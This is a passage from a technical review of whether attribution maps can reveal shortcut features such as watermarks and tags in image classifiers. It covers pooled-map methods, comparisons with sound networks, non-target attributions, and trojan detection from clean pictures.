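Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and kind of network. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in RIW, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained 2 to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures.

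The figure of 2 to 3% slightly understates how much the maps reflect the training setting, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark's own large effect inflates the total variation. For watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the training setting explains roughly 10 to 20%. The maps therefore contain some information about what the network learned. But an auditor normally has one network and no balanced counterpart to compare it with, and an RIW of 1.8 in a single map would be unremarkable whether or not the network depends on the watermark.

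Oddly, the networks that had never encountered a watermark gave it the most importance. This may be partly accurate, because the watermark did affect their predictions. Their AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images carried one. The maps for the balanced networks are a clearer false alarm, but even they may not be entirely wrong, because a network may have to detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues call a feature used in this way a suppressor. An attribution map cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, and Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" a network for using a suppressor could make it worse.

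### Turning the colours around

Computers usually store white as a high number and black as zero. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, which leaves the picture unchanged. The new networks performed almost exactly as before. The AUC of the confounded ones fell from 0.922 to 0.782 on balanced pictures, which shows that they still relied on the watermark.

Several of the maps also reversed. For all three kinds of network, GradientSHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark in the usual way. An auditor using one of the other three methods might have cleared a network even though the watermark was misleading it.

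Integrated Gradients probably has trouble with a light watermark under the reversed coding for the same reason it misses black bars against a black baseline. Its default baseline is zero, and the watermark's pixel values are far from zero in the usual coding but close to it in the reversed one.

A companion experiment used an artefact with no location in the image. The researchers took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and stored each as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The networks relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.968 on pictures with the same confound but only 0.643 on pictures in which lightness carried no information.

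For four of the five methods, the lightness channel received more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution did better, since its maps barely changed with the picture's brightness for networks that did not rely on lightness. For the confounded networks, it gave the lightness channel slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, which is roughly what a correct method should do. But Deconvolution separated the networks poorly in the watermark experiment, so this result is only weak support for using it.

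### What is left of the horse story

Clark and colleagues designed these experiments to address the horse watermark. They accept that the tag was a real shortcut and that a heatmap marked it, but they dispute the inference that the heatmap marked the tag because the classifier relied on it. A tag with sharp edges and high contrast might have stood out even if the classifier had ignored it. They suspect that the same coincidence of visual prominence and relevance makes attribution maps look better than they are in medicine, where lesions are often brighter or darker than the tissue around them.

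There are reasons not to accept Clark and colleagues' conclusion in full. In the horse study, the neural network received the same photograph as the model that relied on the tag, but its heatmap did not mark the tag, as it would have if contrast alone were responsible. The model that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, whereas Clark and colleagues tested one standard design of convolutional network. They also used absolute values, which discard the sign. If the watermark consistently raised the "dog" score in the confounded networks but had mixed effects in the balanced ones, signed maps might have separated the two better. They also did not test occlusion, which did best in the trojan experiment and measures the change in the score directly.

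They acknowledge some of this, writing that the choice of architecture could matter, that they did not tune the methods, and that what a network has learned still has some influence on its maps. They argue that tuning usually requires knowing in advance what the map should highlight, and an auditor doesn't know that.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the auditor does next. An auditor who treats a highlighted watermark as a lead and edits it out to see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, loses only a little time. But one who treats the map itself as evidence of a shortcut would have faulted the balanced networks along with the confounded ones. The reversed-colour result is more worrying for both, because an auditor who sees nothing suspicious has nothing to follow up.

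### Pooling maps over a whole dataset

A single map may be misleading, and inspecting thousands of them is impractical, so several methods combine maps from many pictures. The simplest is to average them, which works only if the artefact is in roughly the same position in each picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model's average heatmap for horses was strongest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tags were. Its average heatmap for boats was strongest along the bottom, where the water was. The network's average heatmaps were strongest near the centre.

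Their main proposal, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps into groups. A program computes a heatmap for each picture of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and links each one to those it most resembles. It then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links indicate how many well-separated groups there are. A person then looks at the groups and decides what the heatmaps in each have in common.

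For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other equipment from riding events. SpRAy also revealed that the neural network had learned to use the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. They had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

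The aeroplane result is better evidence for attribution maps than the horse result, because nobody suspected the padding beforehand and a plain blue border has no sharp edges to attract attention. But it is only one success, and pooling maps does not necessarily remove the problem that Clark and colleagues describe. They extracted the main pattern of variation from the maps of 1,440 watermarked test pictures, and the watermark was clearly visible in it for every method, even for networks trained without watermarks. Similar heatmaps could therefore mean only that the pictures contain a similar object.

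By contrast, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applied SpRAy to handwritten digits with colour as the artefact, and the maps split clearly into groups for networks that had learned to use the colour. These maps depended on training far more than the cat and dog maps did, although coloured digits are much simpler than photographs.

A more recent method builds the comparison between networks into the procedure. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, call it OSCAR, and use it to check whether a classifier relies on an attribute such as a patient's sex. It needs three networks:

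- the one under test, T
- a baseline, B, that learned the same task from training data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels
- a network, A, that learned to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR computes maps for the same test pictures with all three, divides the pictures into regions, and ranks the regions by average importance. Taking the median rank of each region over all the pictures gives one ranking per network. It then calculates a partial correlation:

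ρ = corr(e_T, e_A)

Here e_T is what remains of T's ranking after subtracting a straight-line prediction from B's ranking, and e_A is the same for A. A high value means that T differs from the baseline in the regions that also matter for predicting the attribute. If a bright object is marked as important in all three networks' maps, subtracting the baseline should remove much of its effect, which partly answers the objection from salience.

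The researchers tried the method on three datasets. When only 50 of 10,000 training pictures of faces were exceptions to the link between blond hair and women, the partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. So these pooled maps, made with Grad-CAM, changed with what the network had learned.

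The correlation also measured how much the faces network relied on gender information, which its activations alone did not show. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from those activations about as well after balanced training (an AUC of 0.97) as after heavily skewed training (0.98), but the network trained on balanced data relied on that information far less.

However, OSCAR requires the auditor to name the attribute in advance, have labels for it, obtain enough balanced data to train two more networks, and use images that are roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same thing in each. Faces and chest X-rays meet the last condition, but photographs of sharks do not.

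*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) needs only the name of a suspected feature and a collection of pictures. A model that handles both images and text retrieves the 50 pictures that best match the name and locates the feature in each. The method then hides the feature and averages the change in the classifier's probability for the chosen class. This is occlusion applied to a named object, and as with other forms of occlusion, the covered patch may itself disturb the classifier. Tokas, Nair and colleagues try to limit this by choosing among seven ways of filling the gap, such as blurring it.

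| Method | Pictures it needs | What else it needs | Must the auditor already suspect the artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged heatmaps | Many of the affected class, with the artefact in a similar place | Nothing | No |
| SpRAy | Many of the affected class, with the artefact in a fair number of them | A person to interpret the groups | No |
| OSCAR | Roughly aligned pictures with labels for the class and the attribute | Balanced training data and two extra networks | Yes |
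| Hide and Seek | Pictures of any class that show the artefact | The artefact's name | Yes |

An auditor with no white-shark pictures could run Hide and Seek on pictures of empty cages or caged tiger sharks and measure the effect on the probability of "white shark", but would first have to think of cages as a possible artefact. SpRAy can find an artefact that nobody has thought of, but in the horse and aeroplane cases it used pictures of horses and aeroplanes.

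## What do attribution maps show when none of the inspected images contains the artefact?

Suppose someone receives the Fisher vector model from the horse study and has only untagged photographs to check it with. If the model classifies them correctly and the heatmaps mark the horses, that person will probably approve it. The fault appears later, when the model classifies a tagged photograph of a cat as a horse. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) describe a similar case in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, and they expect it to be common because many people use models that others trained on data the users can't inspect.

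Pooling the maps, as SpRAy does, would not help here because none of the images contains the artefact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) explains that such methods assume a model treats images with the artefact differently from images without it.

The attribution map of an image without the artefact might still look wrong in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues designed an experiment to test this in their 2022 paper, which also describes a hypothetical engineer with a faulty arthritis classifier.

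### A faulty network and a sound network

The experiments used networks trained on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray ("bone age"), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The artefact was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. It was added to the training images of a single class, which for the hand X-rays was "pre-puberty".

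To check that a network had learned to use the artefact, they took clean pictures that it did not assign to the affected class, added the artefact, and counted how often the answer changed to that class:

spurious score = P(x⁺ gets the affected class | x does not)

x is a clean picture and x⁺ is the same picture with the artefact. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts.

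The researchers then compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines differences in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. If F(x) is the faulty network's map, N(x) is the sound network's map, and G is a map with all the importance on the artefact, their three measures are:

known-artefact detection = SSIM(F(x⁺), G)

cause for concern = SSIM(F(x), N(x))

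false alarm = SSIM(N(x⁺), F(x⁺))

A good method would score high on the detection measure and low on the other two. Of the three measures, only "cause for concern" uses images without the artefact. A high score on it means that the faulty network's maps look like those of a sound network, so an auditor has no reason to suspect the network.

They tested four methods, including Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during backpropagation. The table shows the results for bone age with the hospital tag. Its last column compares the sound network's map of a tagged picture with G.

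| Method | Known-artefact detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | Sound network's map compared with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

On the knee and dog tasks, "cause for concern" was 0.32 to 0.42 for the first three methods and about 0.65 for Guided Backprop. The last column fits the earlier finding that maps also mark watermarks a network doesn't use. On the dog task, the sound network's gradient map matched G slightly better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71).

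Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can confirm reliance on a visible artefact the auditor already suspects, but cannot reliably reveal an unknown one. They therefore advise using images that contain the suspected artefact and producing maps for the affected class. Even this did not work for the blurred background, where known-artefact detection scores on the hand X-rays were between 0.13 and 0.21. In their study of human readers, people who saw SmoothGrad maps did not clearly reject a faulty network even when told about possible artefacts.

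The guidance is sensible, but it does not follow from the "cause for concern" figures.

### Is a similarity of 0.37 high or low?

The paper gives a rough scale for SSIM, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. A score of 0.37 is therefore weak, meaning that the sound and faulty networks produced visibly different maps of the same clean pictures. By this measure, that should count in the gradient's favour. Only the results for Guided Backprop look like the failure the paper describes.

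Two comparisons make the figures harder to interpret. The two networks' gradient maps were less alike on clean pictures (0.37) than on tagged ones (0.51), so the networks would apparently be easier to tell apart without the tag. "Cause for concern" was lower for the blur (0.28) than for the tag, although the gradient barely marked the blur even when present. Both results would make sense if most of the difference between two networks' maps had nothing to do with the artefact.

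One could find out by comparing sound networks with each other. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, so they could have made this comparison, but the paper does not report it.

A chest X-ray study from two years earlier suggests what it might have shown. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design twice on the same images, with no planted artefact. On the pneumonia task, the two networks had almost the same AUC (0.936 and 0.940), but the average SSIM between their SmoothGrad maps was only 0.270. On a collapsed-lung task, it was 0.176. Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps also scored below 0.5 on both tasks.

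SmoothGrad maps of different X-rays from a single network were more alike (a similarity of about 0.31 on either task) than maps of the same X-ray from the two networks. A similarity of 0.37 or 0.39 between the maps of a faulty network and a sound one could therefore be ordinary. The comparison is loose because the images and network designs differ, and because Arun and colleagues kept the signs of the map values, while the gradient maps in the 2022 experiment used absolute values.

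*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such variation. Take a two-class classifier that predicts from the sign of a score h(x), and a largely arbitrary function g. Within each region where the classifier gives one answer, the paper adds a constant to g so that its sign matches that of h. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the new classifier gives every input the same label as the old one but has the gradient of g everywhere except in a thin zone near the boundary between the classes.

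Explaining the difference between two class scores solved the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret raised. It does not help here because h is already such a difference, and the new classifier keeps the same labels but not the same probabilities.

Ordinary training also produces variation of this kind. On a credit-risk dataset, Black and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy agreed, on average, on fewer than two of the five most important features. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that explanations differ when the same network is retrained with a different random seed or order of examples, and attributes this to the networks learning different features. If that is right, the maps may be accurate, but a difference between two of them is weak evidence of a fault.

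Guided Backprop has the opposite weakness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that its maps look much like the input picture combined with the output of an edge detector. This probably explains why a sound and a faulty network got such similar maps, since both received the same picture.

The SSIM scale is a convention. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) found that blurring the maps of two networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet made the maps more alike, although blurring a map does not change the network.

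Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, show how misleading SSIM can be. When they ran the three measures on imitation maps, "cause for concern" was 0.996 for maps of pure noise and 0.991 for maps from an ideal method. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues estimated the SSIM of two noise images at less than 0.00023. The results probably differ because the SSIM formula contains small constants to prevent division by zero, which dominate when the values in the maps are tiny compared with the range the program assumes. The same SSIM value may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

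### Why a clean picture's map might change at all

The two-feature example suggests what a genuine difference would look like. The faulty classifier's white-shark score was 2s + 3c, where s is shark shape and c is cage. A sound classifier might use 5s instead, and both would give a caged shark a score of 5.

For a white shark in open water, s is 1 and c is 0. Integrated Gradients gives the shark shape 2 points in the faulty classifier and 5 in the sound one, and gives the cage none in either. The faulty classifier depends less on the shark because it also relies on the cage, but the only sign of this is a weaker mark on the shark. Programs that draw maps usually rescale them so that the strongest pixel is the brightest, which makes the two maps look identical. An auditor could not know that 2 was low without a sound classifier for comparison.

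For the coral reef, s and c are both 0, and Integrated Gradients gives zeros for both classifiers. So, at least in this example, clean pictures of the affected class are more useful than pictures of other classes. In a real network the classes share most of their activations, and learning a shortcut for one class may slightly change how the network processes all the others.

These changes need not appear where the artefact would have been. In Clark and colleagues' cat and dog experiment, attribution maps gave the watermark's area about average importance once the watermark was gone, even for networks that relied on it.

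### Training a program to read the maps

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader and the similarity index with a second classifier, which takes one map and predicts whether the network that produced it was faulty or sound. If its accuracy is higher than the 50% expected from guessing, the maps must contain information about the fault, whether or not a person could notice it.

There is a precise quantity behind this. When half the maps come from faulty networks, the lowest average loss any reader can achieve, measured in bits, is

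lowest loss = 1 − D(maps from faulty networks, maps from sound networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same maps equally often, and 1 if no map could come from both kinds. Actual readers were too far from ideal to estimate D well, so the researchers used the reader's accuracy as their score instead.

For each artefact, 100 faulty and 100 sound networks were trained to recognise shapes. The reader learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on maps from the other 30. Because the test networks were new to the reader, it could not succeed by memorising the peculiarities of particular networks. This answers the objection to comparing just one faulty network with one sound one.

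The experiments used two collections of artificial pictures, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (computer-drawn solid objects). The artefact was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture. The table gives the reader's accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps.

| Pictures explained | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
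|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected class, with artefact | 90% | 96% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Affected class, clean | 84% | 90% | 86% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Other classes, with artefact | 92% | 87% | 68% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Other classes, clean | 59% | 69% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The bottom row corresponds to the coral reef example. With dSprites, maps of clean pictures from other classes contained a little information about the fault, and maps of clean pictures from the affected class contained much more, as the shark example would suggest. With 3dshapes, the reader was almost always right, even for clean pictures from other classes.

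The researchers had not expected this. Their imitation of an ideal method, which marks the artefact or the place where it would normally be, gave only 49% accuracy on clean pictures of other classes. They note that a person looking at the real 3dshapes maps would see nothing obviously wrong. The similarity index was not very informative either. For the square in 3dshapes, "cause for concern" was 0.83, which is high similarity on the 2022 scale, even though the reader separated the two kinds of network perfectly.

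So it is too strong to say that maps of clean pictures contain no trace of the artefact. But this is little help to an auditor, because the reader needed maps from 70 faulty networks that all had the same artefact, and anyone who can produce those already knows what the artefact is. The reader outputs only "faulty" or "sound", so it can detect the fault but not identify it. It may also respond to any consistent difference in how the researchers trained the two kinds of network, even one unrelated to reliance on the artefact. And computer-drawn solid objects vary far less than photographs of reefs, so a slight change in a map is easier to detect.

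### Comparing a suspect with twelve sound networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used real photographs and included the baseline that the "cause for concern" measure lacks. They trained 12 sound ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. For each picture, they computed a map with the suspect network and with all 12 sound ones, and calculated an anomaly score:

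A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the sound maps) / (average distance between the sound maps)

A score of about 1 means the suspect's map differs from the sound maps no more than they differ from each other. They measured distance with LPIPS, which uses a separate network and agrees fairly well with people's judgements of visual similarity. They made the maps for the predicted class, averaged A over 50 ordinary ImageNet pictures, and counted the suspect as detected if its average was higher than that of each of the 12 sound networks.

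For four of the suspect networks, the artefact was the number of the correct class, printed in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training pictures. Another six networks contained trojans, three were trained without pictures of one class, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many of each kind the methods detected.

| Method | Class number (4 networks) | Trojan (6) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
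|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backprop | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the last two) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Integrated Gradients result is the best evidence that clean photographs can reveal a spurious feature. The method detected all four networks that relied on the class number, and did so again with two other versions of the distance. A sound network would sometimes exceed the other 12 by chance, but Integrated Gradients flagged none of the four networks in the last two columns, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

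The same method missed five of the six trojans, possibly because a trojan's trigger doesn't replace evidence from the object. A class number appears together with the object it identifies, so it can replace part of that evidence, as the cage did in the shark example. A trigger appears in pictures unrelated to its class, and the network still needs the whole shark to recognise clean pictures of sharks, so the maps of those pictures should change little. This can't fully explain the misses, though, since Guided Backprop detected four of the trojans.

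Every class in the experiment was affected because each had its own number, so every clean photograph in the test came from an affected class. The success therefore provides little evidence about whether attribution maps can reveal a spurious feature when no images of the affected class are available.

Denain and Steinhardt describe their test as deliberately easy, so they give more weight to the failures than to the successes. Real networks differ in design and training as well as in random seed, which would make the maps from sound networks more varied and a faulty network's map harder to notice. Denain and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a set of sound networks is often unavailable. An auditor who had 12 sound networks for the same task could recommend using one of them instead of the network being audited.

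A further experiment tested whether the anomaly score could identify the pictures that trigger the fault. It mixed 40 clean pictures with 40 that showed a class number and measured how well the score separated them (0.5 is guessing). Integrated Gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 for the three networks with fewer numbers in their training data, but 0.42 for the network trained with a number in every picture. Grad-CAM was close to guessing for all four. So a method that detects a fault from clean pictures does not always detect the artefact when it is present.

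### From a difference to an artefact

Even when a map differs clearly from those of sound networks, the auditor still has to work out what caused the difference. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training pictures of sheep. Without the square, the network often classified sheep as cows. A Grad-CAM map for one of these errors mostly marked the sheep. An auditor would know from the answer "cow" that something was wrong, but the map would suggest a problem with the sheep's appearance and give no hint of a red square.

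They found the square by turning to the training data. Their method compares how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce the loss on the misclassified picture with the change needed for each training picture:

S = cos(∇_θ L(test picture), ∇_θ L(training picture))

Here L is the loss and θ the parameters. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares. The gradient of S with respect to the pixels of such a picture gave a map that marked the square. This is one illustrated case with a conspicuous artefact, but the approach identifies the artefact as well as detecting a fault. It works because the researchers had training pictures of the affected class that contained the artefact.

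Linhardt and colleagues accept that the artefact may remain unknown and try to make it harmless. Their method multiplies each activation a_i in a layer by

c_i = E[a_i²] / (E[a_i²] + λ)

where E is the average over the clean pictures that the user has, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, an activation whose square averages 4 keeps 80% of its strength, while one that is always zero on those pictures is cut to nothing. If the network has an activation for horse tags and no available picture contains a tag, the correction removes it. A refined version applies the same rule to combinations of activations, because a single activation often serves both legitimate and spurious features. They report that the corrected networks relied much less on the hidden artefacts and were more accurate on new data containing them.

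The correction depends on having pictures of the affected class without the artefact. With photographs of white sharks in open water, it would keep the activations for sharks and weaken those for cages. If the only photographs were of coral reefs, the activations for sharks might be as low as those for cages, and the correction would remove both.

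## Does it help to compute the map for a class the model did not predict?

An auditor can compute an attribution map for any class, not only the one the classifier predicted. Given a photograph of a coral reef, the auditor can map which parts of it count for or against "white shark", and then do the same for every other class. If these maps reveal the cage as a spurious feature, attribution methods do not need white-shark images to detect it, and the claim by Boreiko and colleagues is wrong.

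The objection is clearly right for some pictures. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tiger shark, taken from inside a cage, because "tiger shark" scores 6 and "white shark" only 3. A map for "tiger shark" might leave the cage bars blank, but a map for "white shark" can mark them, since every method in the two-feature example gave a cage a positive value for that class. A map for an unpredicted class is most useful in cases like this, where an artefact raises a score without changing the answer. If the bars had pushed "white shark" into first place, the auditor would have had a visible error to investigate, and the map for the predicted class would have been enough.

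Checking maps for classes the model did not predict is also a lot of work. An auditor who has no reason to suspect "white shark" in particular would have to inspect 100,000 maps to check 100 photographs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Evidence that depends on what is missing

Hesse and colleagues make the most developed case for such maps, which they call non-target attributions. They are mainly interested in features whose absence raises a score. In their definition, a neuron (which can be a class score) encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the neuron's value:

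f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A network can do this with a negative weight on the concept and a positive contribution from another source, such as a different feature or the constant b_k. For example, a classifier might lower the "coral reef" score whenever bars appear. A reef photograph would then get its label partly because it contains no bars, but a map of that photograph would have no bars to mark. An auditor can instead compute the "coral reef" map on pictures of other classes, some of which contain bars. The bars should then get a negative value. To find the shark cage, the auditor would do the same calculation for "white shark" and look for positive values.

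One experiment tested this idea on a tiny network with 20,000 artificial images. Each image contained 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and half also contained one green pixel, which the network had to detect. When an image had no green pixel, Integrated Gradients for the "no green" class marked only the red and blue pixels. When an image had one, the map for "no green" correctly gave the green pixel a negative value. But the map for "green" also gave negative values to red and blue pixels, although they carry no information about the label. The network's weights confirm that these pixels lowered the "green" score, so the map was accurate, but an auditor might have mistaken the negative values for evidence of a shortcut.

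Their second technique is a change to feature visualisation, which normally looks for the input that activates a neuron most. They look for the input that activates it least:

x̂ = argmin_x z_j(x)

Here z_j(x) is the value of neuron j before the network sets negative values to zero. For ImageNet classifiers, they searched the validation photographs for the 48 by 48 pixel patches that gave each channel (one of a layer's activation maps) its lowest values. They then pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated the channel most. The table gives the average activation over all channels in the last layer before the class scores.

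| Patch added | ResNet-50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.16 | 2.68 |
| One that activates the channel most | 0.25 | 3.88 |
| One that activates the channel least | 0.03 | 0.94 |

Some drop was to be expected, because the patches were chosen for their low activation. But the effect carried over to other photographs and was statistically significant for 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels.

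The effect of suppression on the classifier's answers is less clear. Pasting the eight least activating patches for each photograph's most important channel into the photograph changed 84% of the answers, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses one class often contains evidence for another. When every activation was prevented from rising, only 8.2% of the answers changed, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so most of the changes came from what the patches added. The experiment used only one channel per photograph, so suppression may matter more than these results suggest.

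Both techniques, as applied to ImageNet, depend on the concept appearing somewhere in the inspected pictures. Hesse and colleagues say this explicitly about non-target attribution, which works because a varied set of pictures will probably include one that shows the concept. If none of the auditor's pictures contains a cage, a map for a different class cannot highlight one.

They also acknowledge how much computation this takes, so they first find the least activating patches and compute maps only for the photographs those patches came from. These maps contained more negative attribution on average than maps of random photographs (178 against 112), so the shortcut finds relevant photographs, although the difference was modest.

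### Coloured patches in skin photographs

In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, pictures of benign lesions often contain colourful patches. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version of the dataset in which all of the benign training pictures and none of the malignant ones had a patch, then tried to stop a network from using the patch.

An existing repair adds a penalty during training for any importance that the map for the correct class gives to the patch. They added the same penalty for the other class:

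loss = usual loss + λ · (|attribution to the patch for "benign"| + |attribution to the patch for "malignant"|)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the share of test pictures that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Patches on benign lesions only | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
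| Penalty on both maps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

After the first repair, the "malignant" map of a benign lesion still gave the patch a clear negative value. The network had mostly stopped using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign, but it still used the patch's absence as evidence that a lesion was malignant. This is good evidence that a map for the unpredicted class can show something the usual map does not.

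The repair by Hesse and colleagues did not fully remove the bias. With both penalties, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. They conclude that the bias is gone because the network scored 0.81 on pictures without patches, the same as a network trained without any patches, but a test without patches can't show what a patch does. The penalty also requires an outline of every patch in the training pictures, so it can only repair a fault that is already known.

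### Presence or absence?

Hesse and colleagues also criticise counterfactual explanations that swap regions between two pictures until the answer changes, because each swap both removes one thing and inserts another. When they applied such a method to the green-pixel network, it correctly picked out the green pixel. But it could not show whether the network was raising the score for "green" because the pixel was present, raising the score for "no green" when it was absent, or both.

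A similar ambiguity could affect a counterfactual that draws bars over a reef, because the bars might raise the score for "white shark" or lower the score for "coral reef". Comparing both scores before and after the change would usually show which happened. The distinction hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know about the cage, because the two kinds of network can give the same probabilities for every picture, as in the earlier example. It matters more to someone repairing the network, as the skin experiment shows.

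### Clean pictures and every possible class

The coral reef without a cage is the harder test. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on detecting trojans in a network without having a picture of the trigger.

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, computed gradient maps of clean pictures for every class the network could output. They expected the map for the trojan's target class to highlight the trigger's usual location regardless of the picture. They scored each class by combining the map's total importance, its roughness, and how much it changed between pictures. They flagged a class as a trojan target if its score fell below the median by more than twice the typical distance of all classes from the median.

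This worked well on small pictures of traffic signs. The index was between 3.04 and 4.03 for 20 trojaned networks and 1.34 for a clean one, and the method identified the correct target class out of 43 every time. So gradient maps of clean pictures can reveal which class is affected. This fits the two-feature example, where the raw gradient could register a cage that was not in the picture.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would work for the shark cage. The target class was the same in all 20 networks, the researchers compared them with only one clean network, and they weighted the three measurements differently for each dataset. The triggers in the main tests had fixed positions, which helps make the maps similar across pictures, whereas a cage can appear anywhere in a photograph. For a faint trigger covering the whole picture, the index was only 2.24.

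Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, looked at neurons in the last layer before the class scores instead of pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. For each class, compute how much each neuron contributes to that class's score, averaged over clean pictures, and rank the neurons.
2. Starting from the top of the ranking, set more and more neurons to twice the layer's highest activation, and record how the network's accuracy falls.
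3. Give the resulting curves for all the classes to a second network, which predicts whether the first one contains a trojan.

If a few neurons encode the trigger, forcing them to be active has much the same effect as showing the trigger, and accuracy falls quickly. In a clean network, accuracy falls more gradually.

The first step is consistent with the earlier finding that most methods give an absent feature no attribution, because one neuron often responds to several things. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to bars and weakly to straight coral branches, and has a weight of 5 for "white shark". If its activation on the reef picture is 0.1, gradient times activation gives it an attribution of 0.5, even though there is no cage. A neuron that responded only to bars would get zero. Sikka and colleagues call the neurons that encode the trigger "ghost neurons", and their method depends on these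 neurons being partly active in clean pictures.

They tested it on 810 networks that recognise digits and 3,112 that recognise artificial traffic signs, about half of them trojaned. The traffic-sign networks came from three increasingly varied rounds of TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. With Integrated Gradients, the AUC was 0.95 for the digit networks and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 for the three TrojAI rounds. A well-known method that tries to reconstruct the trigger had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70 on the same networks.

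The results depended on the kind of trojan. In the second round, the AUC was 0.83 for triggers shaped like polygons and 0.65 for photographic filters that changed the whole picture. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on pictures of every class, but 0.55, close to guessing, when it worked on only one. Trojans were also harder to detect when fewer of the training pictures contained the trigger, so natural artefacts as uncommon as the watermark on the apple pictures may be hard to detect too.

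Sikka and colleagues support part of the argument for the method with a theorem about a two-class network, treating the weights in the last layer as the attributions. If training makes the network respond to slightly altered versions of the trigger, each update also pushes the weights towards zero, and only those on features that respond strongly to the trigger stay away from zero. The trigger's influence therefore becomes concentrated in a few neurons. The method also requires those neurons to have high attributions on clean pictures, which is an observation that the theorem does not prove.

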